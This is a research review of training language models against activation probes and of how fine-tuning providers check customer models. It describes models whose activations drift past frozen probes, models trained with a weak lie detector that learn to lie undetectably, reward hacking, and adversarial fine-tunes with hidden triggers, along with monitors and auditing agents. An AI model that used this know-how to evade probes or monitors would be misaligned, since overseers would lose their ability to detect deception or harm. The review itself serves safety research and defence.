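The probe loss applies the penalty introduced earlier to each probe's score and adds the results. The penalty for probe k reaches zero once its score, zₖ(h), falls to −1. If three probes score a token 0.5, −0.5 and −3, the token's penalty is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2. The researchers used either one probe or a set of 16, and the set flags a token if any of its probes gives a positive score.

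The researchers compute the KL penalty on ordinary, harmless exchanges to keep the model useful. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the new model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.22. With β at 4, the value used for Llama, this adds about 0.9 to the loss, nearly as much as a token adds when a single probe scores it at zero.

Unlike a provider's training run, this one includes no customer data that might reward harmful answers.

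### Why frozen probes fail

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models stayed harmful. Libon and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates how useful an answer is for a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. The score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe.

The activations had moved across the probe's fixed boundary. Those for harmful and harmless answers shifted in the same direction, so the harmful ones crossed to the side that the probe treats as safe, while the two groups remained distinct. An example with six tokens shows why this satisfies the loss:

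| | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 | 1.5 |
| All scores fall by 4, frozen probe | −3, −2, −1 | −7, −6, −5 | 0 |
| The same activations, refitted probe | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 | 1.5 |

Lowering every score by 4 removes the penalty without bringing the groups any closer together. When someone refits the probe, its boundary moves to the new midpoint and the whole penalty returns. A uniform shift therefore gains nothing lasting against an updated probe, which probably explains much of why updating works better. (Lee and colleagues saw scores shift after harmful fine-tuning too, with no penalty on the probe.)

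### What updated probes achieve

Libon and colleagues updated a probe by running the original labelled answers through the changed model and continuing to fit the probe from its current weights. The labels remain correct however much the model changes, because the texts stay the same. Fitting a new probe from scratch after every step gave broadly similar results.

They saved a version of the model after each step and kept only those that retained at least 95% of the original's performance on general benchmarks. They selected the remaining version with the lowest harm score on 100 harmful requests, then tested the selected versions on 40 held-out harmful requests. For comparison, they trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

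| Training | StrongREJECT, Mistral | StrongREJECT, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One updated probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 frozen probes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| DPO with 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Meta's own safety-trained version of the Llama model scored 0.09. It was also easier to jailbreak than the model trained against 16 updated probes. Under two standard attacks, Meta's version scored 0.10 and 0.59, while the probe-trained model scored 0.07 under both. Removing the refusal direction raised the score of Meta's version from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07. Neither jailbreak was designed for models trained against probes, and the researchers warn that an attack adapted to them might succeed.

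They applied the same method to dishonesty in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, with probes at 16 layers and 30 training steps. The MASK test compares the model's answer when asked plainly with its answer under pressure. Honesty is the share of cases in which the second answer does not contradict the first. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe per layer, to 0.70 with a set of 16 non-linear probes, and to 0.75 with a set of 16 linear probes.

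In one case, a user asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers and secret memos, while the trained model objected that the animal was real. The training examples came from a different collection of lies, so the improvement carried over to new situations.

The exact figures are less certain, because the researchers chose the most honest version of each model using the same 100 prompts that produced the reported results. With 100 prompts, each figure also has a standard error of about 0.05, so the differences between the types of probe could be partly chance. An increase of 0.16 or more over the original is harder to explain that way.

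### Harmless answers that are not refusals

When Libon and colleagues used updated probes, the safer Llama and Mistral models they selected explicitly refused in at most 1% of their answers to harmful requests. Instead, the models often changed the subject, gave answers that looked compliant but contained nothing usable, or produced disrupted text, such as endless repetition or a list of numbers. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Disrupted text made up a large share of the answers, especially from Mistral.

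*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026), a short paper on the same method, describes the resulting answers as soft refusals and sycophantic changes of subject. Some are less natural than the title suggests. For example, one answer in the longer study described helping to drive someone to suicide as a wonderful topic, then gave advice on supporting a person at risk.

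A low StrongREJECT score therefore doesn't mean the model gave a good answer. The probe penalty only discourages some activations, so a broken answer can avoid it just as a refusal can. In the honesty experiment, however, the answers stayed coherent and relevant.

The damage seems to be mostly limited to harmful requests. General benchmark scores stayed close to the original, and the models refused at most 6% of 250 safe requests that sound dangerous. But the second test counts only refusals, so it could miss a disrupted answer to a legitimate question.

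Later training easily removed the new safety, which is a more serious problem for a fine-tuning provider. The researchers took the Llama model trained against 16 updated probes and fine-tuned it on 400 harmless conversations, which raised its StrongREJECT score from 0.09 to 0.83. Meta's safety-trained version scored only 0.12 after fine-tuning on the same data. The probe training may have made only a small change to a model that was harmful underneath, and further training may have overridden that change. The researchers did not test this explanation.

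A provider could not safely apply this method once to its own model and then let customers fine-tune the result. It would at least have to keep the probe penalty active during each customer's training, which is a different experiment.

### What a fresh probe can still read

Critics of this kind of training fear that it makes a model's internals unreadable. To test this, Libon and colleagues fitted fresh linear probes to the trained models and measured their AUROC on 250 new examples of each class, using the best layer:

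| Training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Dishonesty, Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| One updated probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| One frozen probe | 0.88 | 0.90 | Not reported |
| 16 frozen probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | Not reported |

Fresh probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well as before. But they detected harmfulness equally well after training against a frozen probe, which had largely failed, and after training against an updated probe, which had largely worked. A fresh probe's AUROC therefore again did not show whether a model was safe.

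The result for harmfulness held on three other datasets, where fresh probes had an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 after training. The result for dishonesty was less consistent. On answers from MASK, probes fitted on the training collection reached only 0.69 to 0.72 after training, compared with 0.73 before. Training lowered AUROC only slightly there, but the probe was not very good at detecting lies told under pressure even before training.

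A provider's deployed monitor can stop working even when a fresh probe can still detect the concept. In the frozen runs, the original probe with its original threshold eventually flagged no harmful answers, while a fresh probe on the same model had an AUROC of up to 0.90. Someone must label examples, fit new weights and choose a new threshold before a fresh probe can flag anything.

It is less clear how well the original probe would work after training with updated probes. The updated probes rotated by up to about 90° during training, but this doesn't show that the original direction had become useless, because probes can point in very different directions and still detect the same thing. Wehner and Fritz, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), fitted ten toxicity probes on different samples of the same data and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, or an angle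 of about 76°. A provider would have to test the original probe directly.

### A probe as a penalty

Wehner and Fritz compared two ways to use a probe in training. The model, Gemma 3 1B without safety training, had to reply to toxic online comments without being toxic. The probe's input was the average activation over a reply at layer 20. The researchers ran each experiment with one random seed and measured toxicity in replies to 100 comments, so a difference of three percentage points is three replies.

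They first added the probe as a direct penalty while training the model on 10,000 toxic comments:

L = L(comments) + λ × p(toxic | h)

where p is the frozen probe's estimate that the activations are toxic, and λ is 1. This resembles a provider's problem more closely than the experiments on Llama and Mistral do, because the data pushes the model towards the behaviour that the penalty discourages.

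The penalty did not help much. Training on the comments raised the share of toxic answers from 22% to 38%, and adding the penalty reduced this to 35%. Stronger penalties didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test with ten probes, the researchers tried values of λ from 1 to 1,000 and three ways of combining the probes. Between 32% and 42% of answers were toxic, compared with 40% without a penalty.

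The penalty only slightly worsened how well the probes ranked answers. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after training without a penalty, and fresh probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that training mostly lowered the scores of toxic and harmless answers together, so a lower threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy. The same thing happened, more severely, to the frozen probes in the harmfulness experiments.

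### A probe as a source of preference labels

The second method uses the probe only to label data. For each of 10,000 comments, the original model writes five replies. The probe picks the least toxic reply as the preferred answer y⁺ and the most toxic one as the rejected answer y⁻. DPO then minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where π is the probability that the new model gives to an answer, π₀ is the original model's, and β is 0.1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. No gradient passes through the probe, and the labels stay fixed while the model changes.

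As a baseline, Wehner and Fritz had an ordinary text classifier choose the pairs. Afterwards, they tested both fresh probes and original probes that had played no part in training.

| Source of labels | Toxic answers | AUROC, unused original probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

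All three runs improved on the original model's 23%. Training on the text classifier reduced toxicity most, but that classifier also graded the test, which gave this run an advantage. Surprisingly, toxicity became harder to read from the model's internals after training on the text classifier than after training on a probe. Training only on outputs may therefore alter a model's internals, although developers often assume it doesn't.

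Wehner and Fritz suggest that preferences based on a probe encourage the model to keep the features that the probe reads. It is not obvious why these preferences would have that effect, since the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of answers, whether or not a probe was used to choose the pairs.

The result may also simply reflect differences in the test texts. Each AUROC comes from the trained model's own answers, and a model that no longer produces its most blatant insults may leave only borderline cases for the probe to classify. Fresh probes also did worse than old ones in the classifier run, which is odd because a well-fitted fresh probe should do at least as well. The fresh probes may have had too few toxic answers to train on. The result needs repeating with more seeds and a fixed set of test answers.

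The two methods are hard to compare directly because the penalty had to counteract toxic training data, while DPO trained only on preference labels. DPO's better result may therefore be partly due to an easier task.

### When lie detectors produce honesty or evasion

Labels from a probe can also teach a model to evade the probe. Cundy and Gleave created a situation in which people prefer a lie if they don't notice it. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has accidentally recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened.

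They fitted a linear probe on 5% of the examples to act as a lie detector for simulated human labellers. The labellers rejected most of the lies that the detector caught, but preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the labels, either with DPO or with reinforcement learning. Three of their runs show how much the outcome varied:

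| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Answers that are lies after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, lying increased abruptly when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. The model then lied in the great majority of its answers, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies. With DPO, the share of answers with lies rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

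The likely reason is that reinforcement learning allows more exploration. The model writes several answers to the same question and gets a separate reward for each, so training can pick out the kinds of lie that succeed. DPO uses one fixed pair of answers per question, which gives much less opportunity for this. Wehner and Fritz's probes may have held up well partly for the same reason.

The detector caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%. A provider that uses the detector only for monitoring might choose the 0.1% threshold to avoid false alarms. If the provider also trains a model on the detector's labels, the same choice could produce a model that lies most of the time.

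The strength of the KL penalty mattered much more with the weaker detector than with the better one. At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The weakest penalties also led the model to fit nearly every reply into one template.

The lie detector still had some use even in the run with 93% lies. Almost all of the answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them while also raising more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would help less with the DPO model, because most of its answers were true.

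These scores come from the original model's activations, so they measure how the wording of the answers changed, but not whether the trained model's own activations also moved away from the probe.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a training method that explores little, a strong KL penalty for moving away from an honest model, and a separate monitor that doesn't influence the labels. They doubt that developers can always use such a strong penalty, since reasoning models tend to be trained with weaker ones.

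### Reading a frozen copy of the model

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B to reduce hallucinations, or false factual claims. As a safeguard, they read probe scores from the original model. Two probes find the factual claims in an answer and flag those that are probably false. The system then prompts the model to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two more probes grade the response as a frozen copy of the original model processes it, and reinforcement learning uses these grades in the reward.

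The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of its answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The 58% figure is therefore a better measure of the whole system than of how far the reward changed the model.

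Prasad and colleagues found that the reward probes were as good at choosing successful corrections when run on the trained model as on the frozen copy, although they tested this with only one seed. They conclude that learning the task was easier for the model than evading the probes, but accept that further optimisation might change this. They also had the original model judge whether each correction was legible and on topic, which made it harder to earn a high reward with nonsense.

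Detection at a fixed threshold was again less impressive than ranking. The probe that flags false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. On the trained model's answers, with the threshold at 0.7, the flagging system caught 56% to 61% of hallucinations, and 85% to 88% of its flags were correct. Prasad and colleagues give no figures for the original model at that threshold, so training may have contributed little to the misses.

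Developers may still want to use probes as rewards, partly because they are cheaper. The researchers spent about $3,800 computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that having a large model with web search grade the same answers would have cost about $344,000.

A second Goodfire paper, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), repeated the harmlessness experiment from ETH Zurich and Tübingen and compared a frozen copy of the model with updated probes. It took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless text, measured it on the frozen copy and used it as a reward. At the same level of general ability, the resulting models were less harmful than those trained with updated probes, and their harmfulness was easier to monitor afterwards. If the updated probes passed gradients into the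 model, as in the original experiment, the two methods also differed in using a reward rather than gradients, so the frozen copy may not explain all of the improvement.

### Good behaviour with a damaged monitor

A model can also improve while the probe used to train it loses accuracy. Fel and colleagues found this when they used probes to discourage cheating on training tasks. When gradients passed through the probe's score, the cheating stopped, but the original probe became much less accurate. Refitting a linear probe restored the accuracy. The original probe remained largely reliable when its score affected only the reward.

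Wong and colleagues got a less reassuring result with rewards alone. They ran the same answers through both the trained and the original model and compared the probe's scores:

shift = score(answer, trained model) − score(answer, original model)

The text is identical, so any shift in the score must come from a change in the activations. If an answer scores 0.9 in the original model and 0.6 in the trained one, the shift is −0.3. A reward penalty based on a general probe produced an average shift of −0.24. The models first cheated in ways that the probe already misjudged, and their activations moved away from the probe only later, when cheating was common.

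A probe fitted on examples from the same task suppressed the cheating, but in new training runs the average shift was still −0.32. A provider that looked only at behaviour would correctly conclude that the intervention had worked, but could easily miss that the probe had become a worse monitor.

The two teams used different probes, models and penalties, so it is unclear which difference explains their diverging results. A provider could easily run Wong and colleagues' comparison in its own case, since it needs only one extra pass through the original model and no new labels.

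Refitting a linear probe also has limits. Fel and colleagues distinguish three ways a probe can stop detecting a concept: the concept can move to a different direction, disappear from the layer, or remain there in a form that no linear probe can detect. As an example of the third, suppose the harmful activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. Multiplying each activation's two numbers does separate them, because the product is 1 for every harmful activation and −1 for every harmless one.

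If a fresh linear probe fails, the concept may still be present and may still influence the answers. In most of Fel and colleagues' experiments, refitting a linear probe was enough to find the concept. But after the researchers used methods that remove a concept's direction, some of the vision models retained information that only a non-linear probe could read.

### The dispute over training on internals

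Zvi Mowshowitz warns in "The Most Forbidden Technique" (2025) that a model trained on interpretability tools may learn to evade them without behaving any better. In February 2026, Neel Nanda argued for studying such training anyway. Besides the arguments described earlier, he points out that some goals may be much easier to specify through a model's internals than through its answers, such as behaving well for the right reasons rather than only because it noticed it was being tested.

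Nanda did not claim that companies should already use these methods on their most advanced models, so the two disagree mainly about whether the research is worth doing, and less about current practice. Nanda was partly answering criticism of Goodfire, a company that wants to use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each training example. Two of the more favourable results, from Prasad and colleagues and from Fel and colleagues, come from Goodfire, which has a stake in the method.

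The frozen-probe experiments confirm part of Mowshowitz's concern. The probe loss reached zero while the models kept helping with harmful requests, so a low loss was no evidence of safety. The results with updated probes are a counterexample to the stronger claim that training on internals can only teach evasion. Libon and colleagues present their results as evidence against an absolute ban on such training, and agree with Nanda that both the benefits and the risks need more research.

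The experiments also partly test Nanda's more specific guesses. Nanda thought developers could probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, and fresh probes did work. Nanda was more worried about regularly refitted probes, because training against them pushes the model to become unreadable in general, not just to avoid one direction. Nanda also expected refitted probes to be more effective than frozen ones, and they were.

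The evidence for the worry is slight so far. When Libon and colleagues fitted a probe from scratch after every step, the best layer remained almost as readable as before, but some later layers became harder to read. Similarly, Fel and colleagues found that a frozen copy preserved monitoring better than updated probes. However, a run of 50 steps is short, and longer training could do more damage.

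It also remains unclear whether rewards are safer than gradients. Nanda thought a reward would probably damage the probe less, while another participant in the debate expected it to do more damage by teaching the model to avoid many probes at once. Fel and colleagues' results favour Nanda's view, but Wong and colleagues showed that a reward alone can move the activations.

Gupta and Jenner showed in 2025 that models can learn to evade probes when trained specifically to do so. Training probably encourages evasion most when a customer's data rewards harmful answers, but none of the experiments with updated probes or frozen copies included such data.

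People who want to keep interpretability out of training care most about deception that a model's answers don't reveal, and they want to reserve internal tools for finding it. Such deception is also the hardest case to test. A careful reader can spot the harmful, toxic and false answers that the researchers studied, so they could tell whether their methods had worked. Nanda adds that nobody yet has a lie detector reliable enough to audit models for hidden deception, and the AUROC of about 0.7 on lies told under pressure, both before and after training, supports that.

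## What a fine-tuning provider can conclude

OpenAI and Microsoft publicly describe how they check a fine-tuned model before a customer can use it, and all of these checks examine text. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes a test of the finished model's behaviour in 13 categories, such as illicit advice, hate and instructions for self-harm. Each category has its own pass threshold, and if too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed.

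Microsoft's 2025 documentation, *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, describes two checks for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Before training, Microsoft screens the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it simulates a conversation with the new model and checks the answers for the same kinds of harm.

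Neither company mentions probes, drift or any other internal signal in these documents. Either may use such signals without disclosing it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a normal internal reading affects the decision to release a customer's model.

OpenAI's checks will soon apply to few new models, because OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and existing customers will be unable to start jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft (2026) was still extending its fine-tuning service in April.

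### An agent that audits the whole job

A fixed set of test questions can miss harm that appears only on unusual inputs. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried to address this problem by having a language model investigate each fine-tuning job. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. It could also run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues, and adapt the benchmark to what it found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

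The researchers tested it on eight adversarial fine-tunes of GPT models, including disguised harmful training, hidden triggers and emergent misalignment. They also tested it on five harmless fine-tunes, which used two general instruction datasets, data about proteins, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times with each of nine sets of tools. The table shows six of these sets.

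| Tools | Detected at 0% false positives | Detected at 1% false positives | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data, both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Training data, both models, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| The same, with summaries of the data | 0% | 4.2% | 0.811 |
| The same, with summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

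The best result, 56.2%, is almost three times what the benchmark achieved alone, but it is uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models. At that sample size, a false positive rate of 1% means a single false alarm, so a few high scores on harmless jobs can determine the detection rate. That is probably why the detection rate seems to drop sharply when summaries are added and recover when code is added, while the AUROC stays at 0.811. Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true false positive rate between about 0.03% and 5.4%, and the audits covered only five models.

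Egler and colleagues got a steadier result with a "super-agent" that read the reports of ten separate audits and then investigated further. With access only to the data and both models, it detected 49.4% of the adversarial fine-tunes without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. Many of the single agent's false alarms may therefore have been chance errors in individual audits. But five harmless models are too few to show that the super-agent's true false-alarm rate is close to zero.

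The agent partly solves the coverage problem, because the customer's data can show which unusual inputs to try. In the disguised cases, it learned the disguise from the training examples and used it to question the original and fine-tuned models. The original model could not follow the disguised questions, while the fine-tuned one gave harmful answers. This works only if the data contains a clue, and the agent did worst on a dataset with no visible sign of harm. Checking samples one at a time has a proven limit, since each can be harmless by itself even when the dataset as a whole is harmful.

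None of the agent's tools read activations. Egler and colleagues expect probes and similar tools to raise the detection rate. An agent could also pass the unusual inputs it finds to a drift monitor, so that the monitor no longer depends on a fixed set of ordinary prompts. Egler and colleagues did not try this.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for adding internal tools. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Auditing agents with these descriptions investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without them, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. The descriptions could therefore help most when the customer's data contains no clue to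 the harm.

However, the descriptions are not reliable enough to prove that a customer did anything wrong. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, they contain made-up details and are expensive to produce, so they are better for suggesting hypotheses that an auditor then checks in another way. Investigating a deliberately misaligned model also cannot show how often the method would wrongly flag an honest customer.

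### When most alarms are false

If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious, 100,000 jobs include 100 malicious ones. An agent with a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 56 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs. Only about 5.3% of the flagged jobs (56 of 1,055) would be malicious.

Neither company's documentation gives the true share of malicious jobs, and the false positive rate is uncertain too. The share of real alarms depends heavily on both:

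| Malicious jobs | 0.1% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 36% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

If one job in 1,000 is malicious and 1% of honest jobs trigger a false alarm, a provider that refused service after every alarm would turn away about 18 honest customers for each malicious one. This policy could still be right if serving a malicious customer did more than 18 times as much damage as refusing an honest one. That is easy to imagine for help with biological weapons, but the policy is hard to defend for most other harms.

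The same alarm is much more useful as a trigger for review. Reviewers find malicious jobs about 53 times as often among flagged jobs (5.3%) as among jobs picked at random (0.1%). They have 1,055 jobs to examine instead of 100,000, and the provider can wait for better evidence before refusing a job. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review, and warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

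The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence. It lowers the chance that a job is malicious only from 0.1% to about 0.04%, because 44 of the 100 malicious jobs raise no alarm. So the provider still has a reason to watch the models from unflagged jobs after release.

Refusing to release a model is also a different decision from treating its customer as malicious. Some of the agent's false alarms were partly correct about the model. The one fine-tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. If a test shows that a model gives dangerous answers, the provider can withhold it whatever the customer intended. (A capable auditor can also jailbreak an ordinary model, so the provider should check whether the original model fails in the same way.)

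### What each check adds during a job

Readings are least informative when a training constraint controls them. If a penalty has held drift at 0.9, that reading shows only that the penalty controlled drift. The constraint may still have made harm less likely, but the evidence for that comes from how models behaved in earlier trials with the same constraint and similar data.

A normal reading can be stronger evidence of safety if the monitor never influenced training. If the rates that Nghiem and colleagues measured on new datasets held for whole jobs, a normal reading would cut the chance of harm from 10% to about 0.2%. On full fine-tuning runs, where the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, the chance would still be at least 2.4%. The provider can use the smaller figure only if the job resembles the runs on which it calibrated the monitor, including any constraint that was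 active. A training loss can also affect a monitor that it doesn't include. Du and colleagues' penalty on projections, for example, also steadied the angle of the refusal direction, although that angle was not part of the penalty.

None of this covers disguised harm, for which nobody has established the monitor's miss rate.

Recalibrating a probe or training a fresh one mostly helps the provider prepare to monitor the model in use. The provider can use a recalibrated threshold to estimate what share of harmless requests the probe will flag, but not how many harmful ones it will catch. A fresh probe that works shows only that the information is still readable. Neither result is a reason to release a model that has failed a behavioural test.

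Behavioural tests come closest to measuring what the provider wants to know. If a model gives no harmful answers to a fair sample of 330 requests of one kind, its true rate of harmful answers to such requests is probably below about 0.9%. This bound applies only to that kind of request in the setting tested. Kaplan's results are a reason to test a reasoning model with reasoning both on and off, and the audits by Egler and colleagues are a reason to include questions adapted to the customer's data.

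A provider might save money by running the full behavioural tests only after an unusual internal reading, much as Nghiem and colleagues propose. It would then learn little about the harmful models that gave normal readings. Testing a random sample of the unflagged models would help, but only slowly. If the agent from the base-rate example screened 100,000 jobs and the provider thoroughly tested 5% of the unflagged ones, the sample would contain almost 5,000 models but, on average, only about two of the 44 malicious ones the agent missed. To measure a miss rate with any precision, the provider has to build harmful fine-tunes of its own, as the researchers did.

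### After release

Once the customer is using the model, the provider can run probes, such as those in CIFR, on each request and also check the answers. Here too the provider needs a low-compute signal to choose what to inspect more closely, because people can't read everything.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's own internal traffic. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a reviewer model, an investigating agent and a human response. OpenAI therefore uses internal signals in a setting similar to this one, but the system does not show what the company does with customers' fine-tuned models. Its *Safety best practices* for developers lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among OpenAI's own safeguards.

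*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes similar systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built against misuse. In both, probes do the first screening and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Google DeepMind's probe reads one middle layer and only the user's input, while Anthropic's reads all layers and also covers the answer. Covering the answer is an advantage with a fine-tuned model, because an emergently misaligned model can give a harmful answer to an innocent question. Neither system addresses models that have learned to evade probes during reinforcement learning.

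Anthropic also runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A fine-tuning provider should expect no better reliability, since Anthropic's researchers know their models well and can study them for months, while a provider has to judge each customer's model quickly.

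Lindsey still considers better internal monitoring urgent, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. As written reasoning shows less of what a model is doing, a provider that relies on text alone will probably miss more.

### Checks that miss the same models

Adding a second held-out measure helps only to the extent that it catches models the first one misses. Suppose two measures each miss a share p of unsafe models, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

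p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Take p = 20%, and let 100 of 1,000 jobs be unsafe. To keep the example simple, every safe model passes both measures.

| Correlation between misses | Unsafe models that pass both | Chance of harm after both passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.2% |

A single measure would also leave a 2.2% chance of harm, so with a correlation of 1 the second is a waste of money.

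Some combinations of checks probably miss many of the same harms. A drift monitor run on ordinary prompts and a behavioural test with ordinary questions can both miss a model that is harmful only in response to disguised requests. A probe that reads the model's decision to refuse may fail when refusal itself fails. Other combinations look more promising. In Kaplan's experiment, the internal reading moved while the model's answers, with reasoning on, barely changed, so each measure provided information the other didn't. An audit of the training data and a probe on later requests also use different inputs, although a good enough disguise might defeat both.

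The overlap is difficult to measure directly. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed only four of 217 dangerous checkpoints on the main test, so even if a second measure had caught three of them, the provider would have learned very little about how often the two fail together. A larger collection of known failures would help, especially if it included several kinds of harm.

If two measures each independently flag 1% of harmless jobs, a provider that reviews every job flagged by either one will review about 2% of harmless jobs. Reviewing only jobs flagged by both reduces this to 0.01%, but misses more harmful jobs. Two independent measures that each have the agent's rates would both flag about 32% of malicious jobs. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, about three quarters of the jobs flagged by both would be malicious.

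That justifies much firmer action than a single alarm would, but only if the agents' errors are independent. The agent gave the protein model high scores because it thought the training data contained false medical information. A second agent with the same misconception would confirm the first one's mistake.

### Retrying until a job passes

Honest customers will sometimes need a second attempt. If a safe model had an independent 1% chance of failing each of OpenAI's 13 categories by accident, about 12% of safe models would fail at least one. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a customer's job that failed the safety checks although the same data and settings had passed before. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem. A provider that allowed only one attempt would have penalised the customer for a fault in the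 service.

But unlimited attempts let customers choose new training data in response to the test results. OpenAI suggests that customers use the list of failed categories to decide what to improve in retraining, and Microsoft asks them to review their data and resubmit. This can make a model safer, as added safety examples did in Du and colleagues' experiments, or it can improve the model just enough in the tested categories to pass. Either way, the test has influenced training and is no longer a held-out measure.

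The provider can reduce this risk by keeping a reserve test whose questions and results the customer never sees. In the earlier example of retries, a model that passed within ten attempts still had a 6.7% chance of being unsafe. Suppose the provider then runs a reserve test once, and it passes 10% of the remaining unsafe models and 95% of the safe ones. A model that passes both tests has about a 0.8% chance of being unsafe, as long as the reserve test does not share the first test's blind spots.

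The reserve also loses value if the customer tries again after each failure, so the provider should record failures across all of the customer's related jobs. It could also send a job to a reviewer after a few failures, since a person can tell whether the customer has fixed the problem or just got lucky.

### Costs to honest customers

False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across customers. The auditing agent rated some harmless fine-tunes as risky, including ones on protein data, insecure code written for teaching, and a language with few speakers online. Customers in medicine, security and small language communities could therefore get most of the false alarms. If these customers submitted 5% of harmless jobs and got all the false alarms, an overall false alarm rate of 1% would mean a rate of 20% for them. A provider should measure the rate separately for these groups before it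 lets an alarm delay a job.

Cost is a smaller problem. The simpler version of the audit cost about $1 per job and took several minutes, while the average fine-tune in the study cost $120. The version with the highest detection rate cost more, and running ten audits for a super-agent would cost at least $10. Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run if its safety evaluation blocks the resulting model, though the customer still loses time.

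Privacy is harder to settle because the most thorough checks involve reading the most customer data. An auditing agent reads the training data, which may contain medical records or trade secrets. Internal signals have an advantage here because trait-space monitoring needs only the model and a fixed set of neutral prompts, and probes on live requests can store a score without the text. But a score doesn't show what caused an alarm, so reviewing one usually means that someone reads what the customer or the customer's users wrote.

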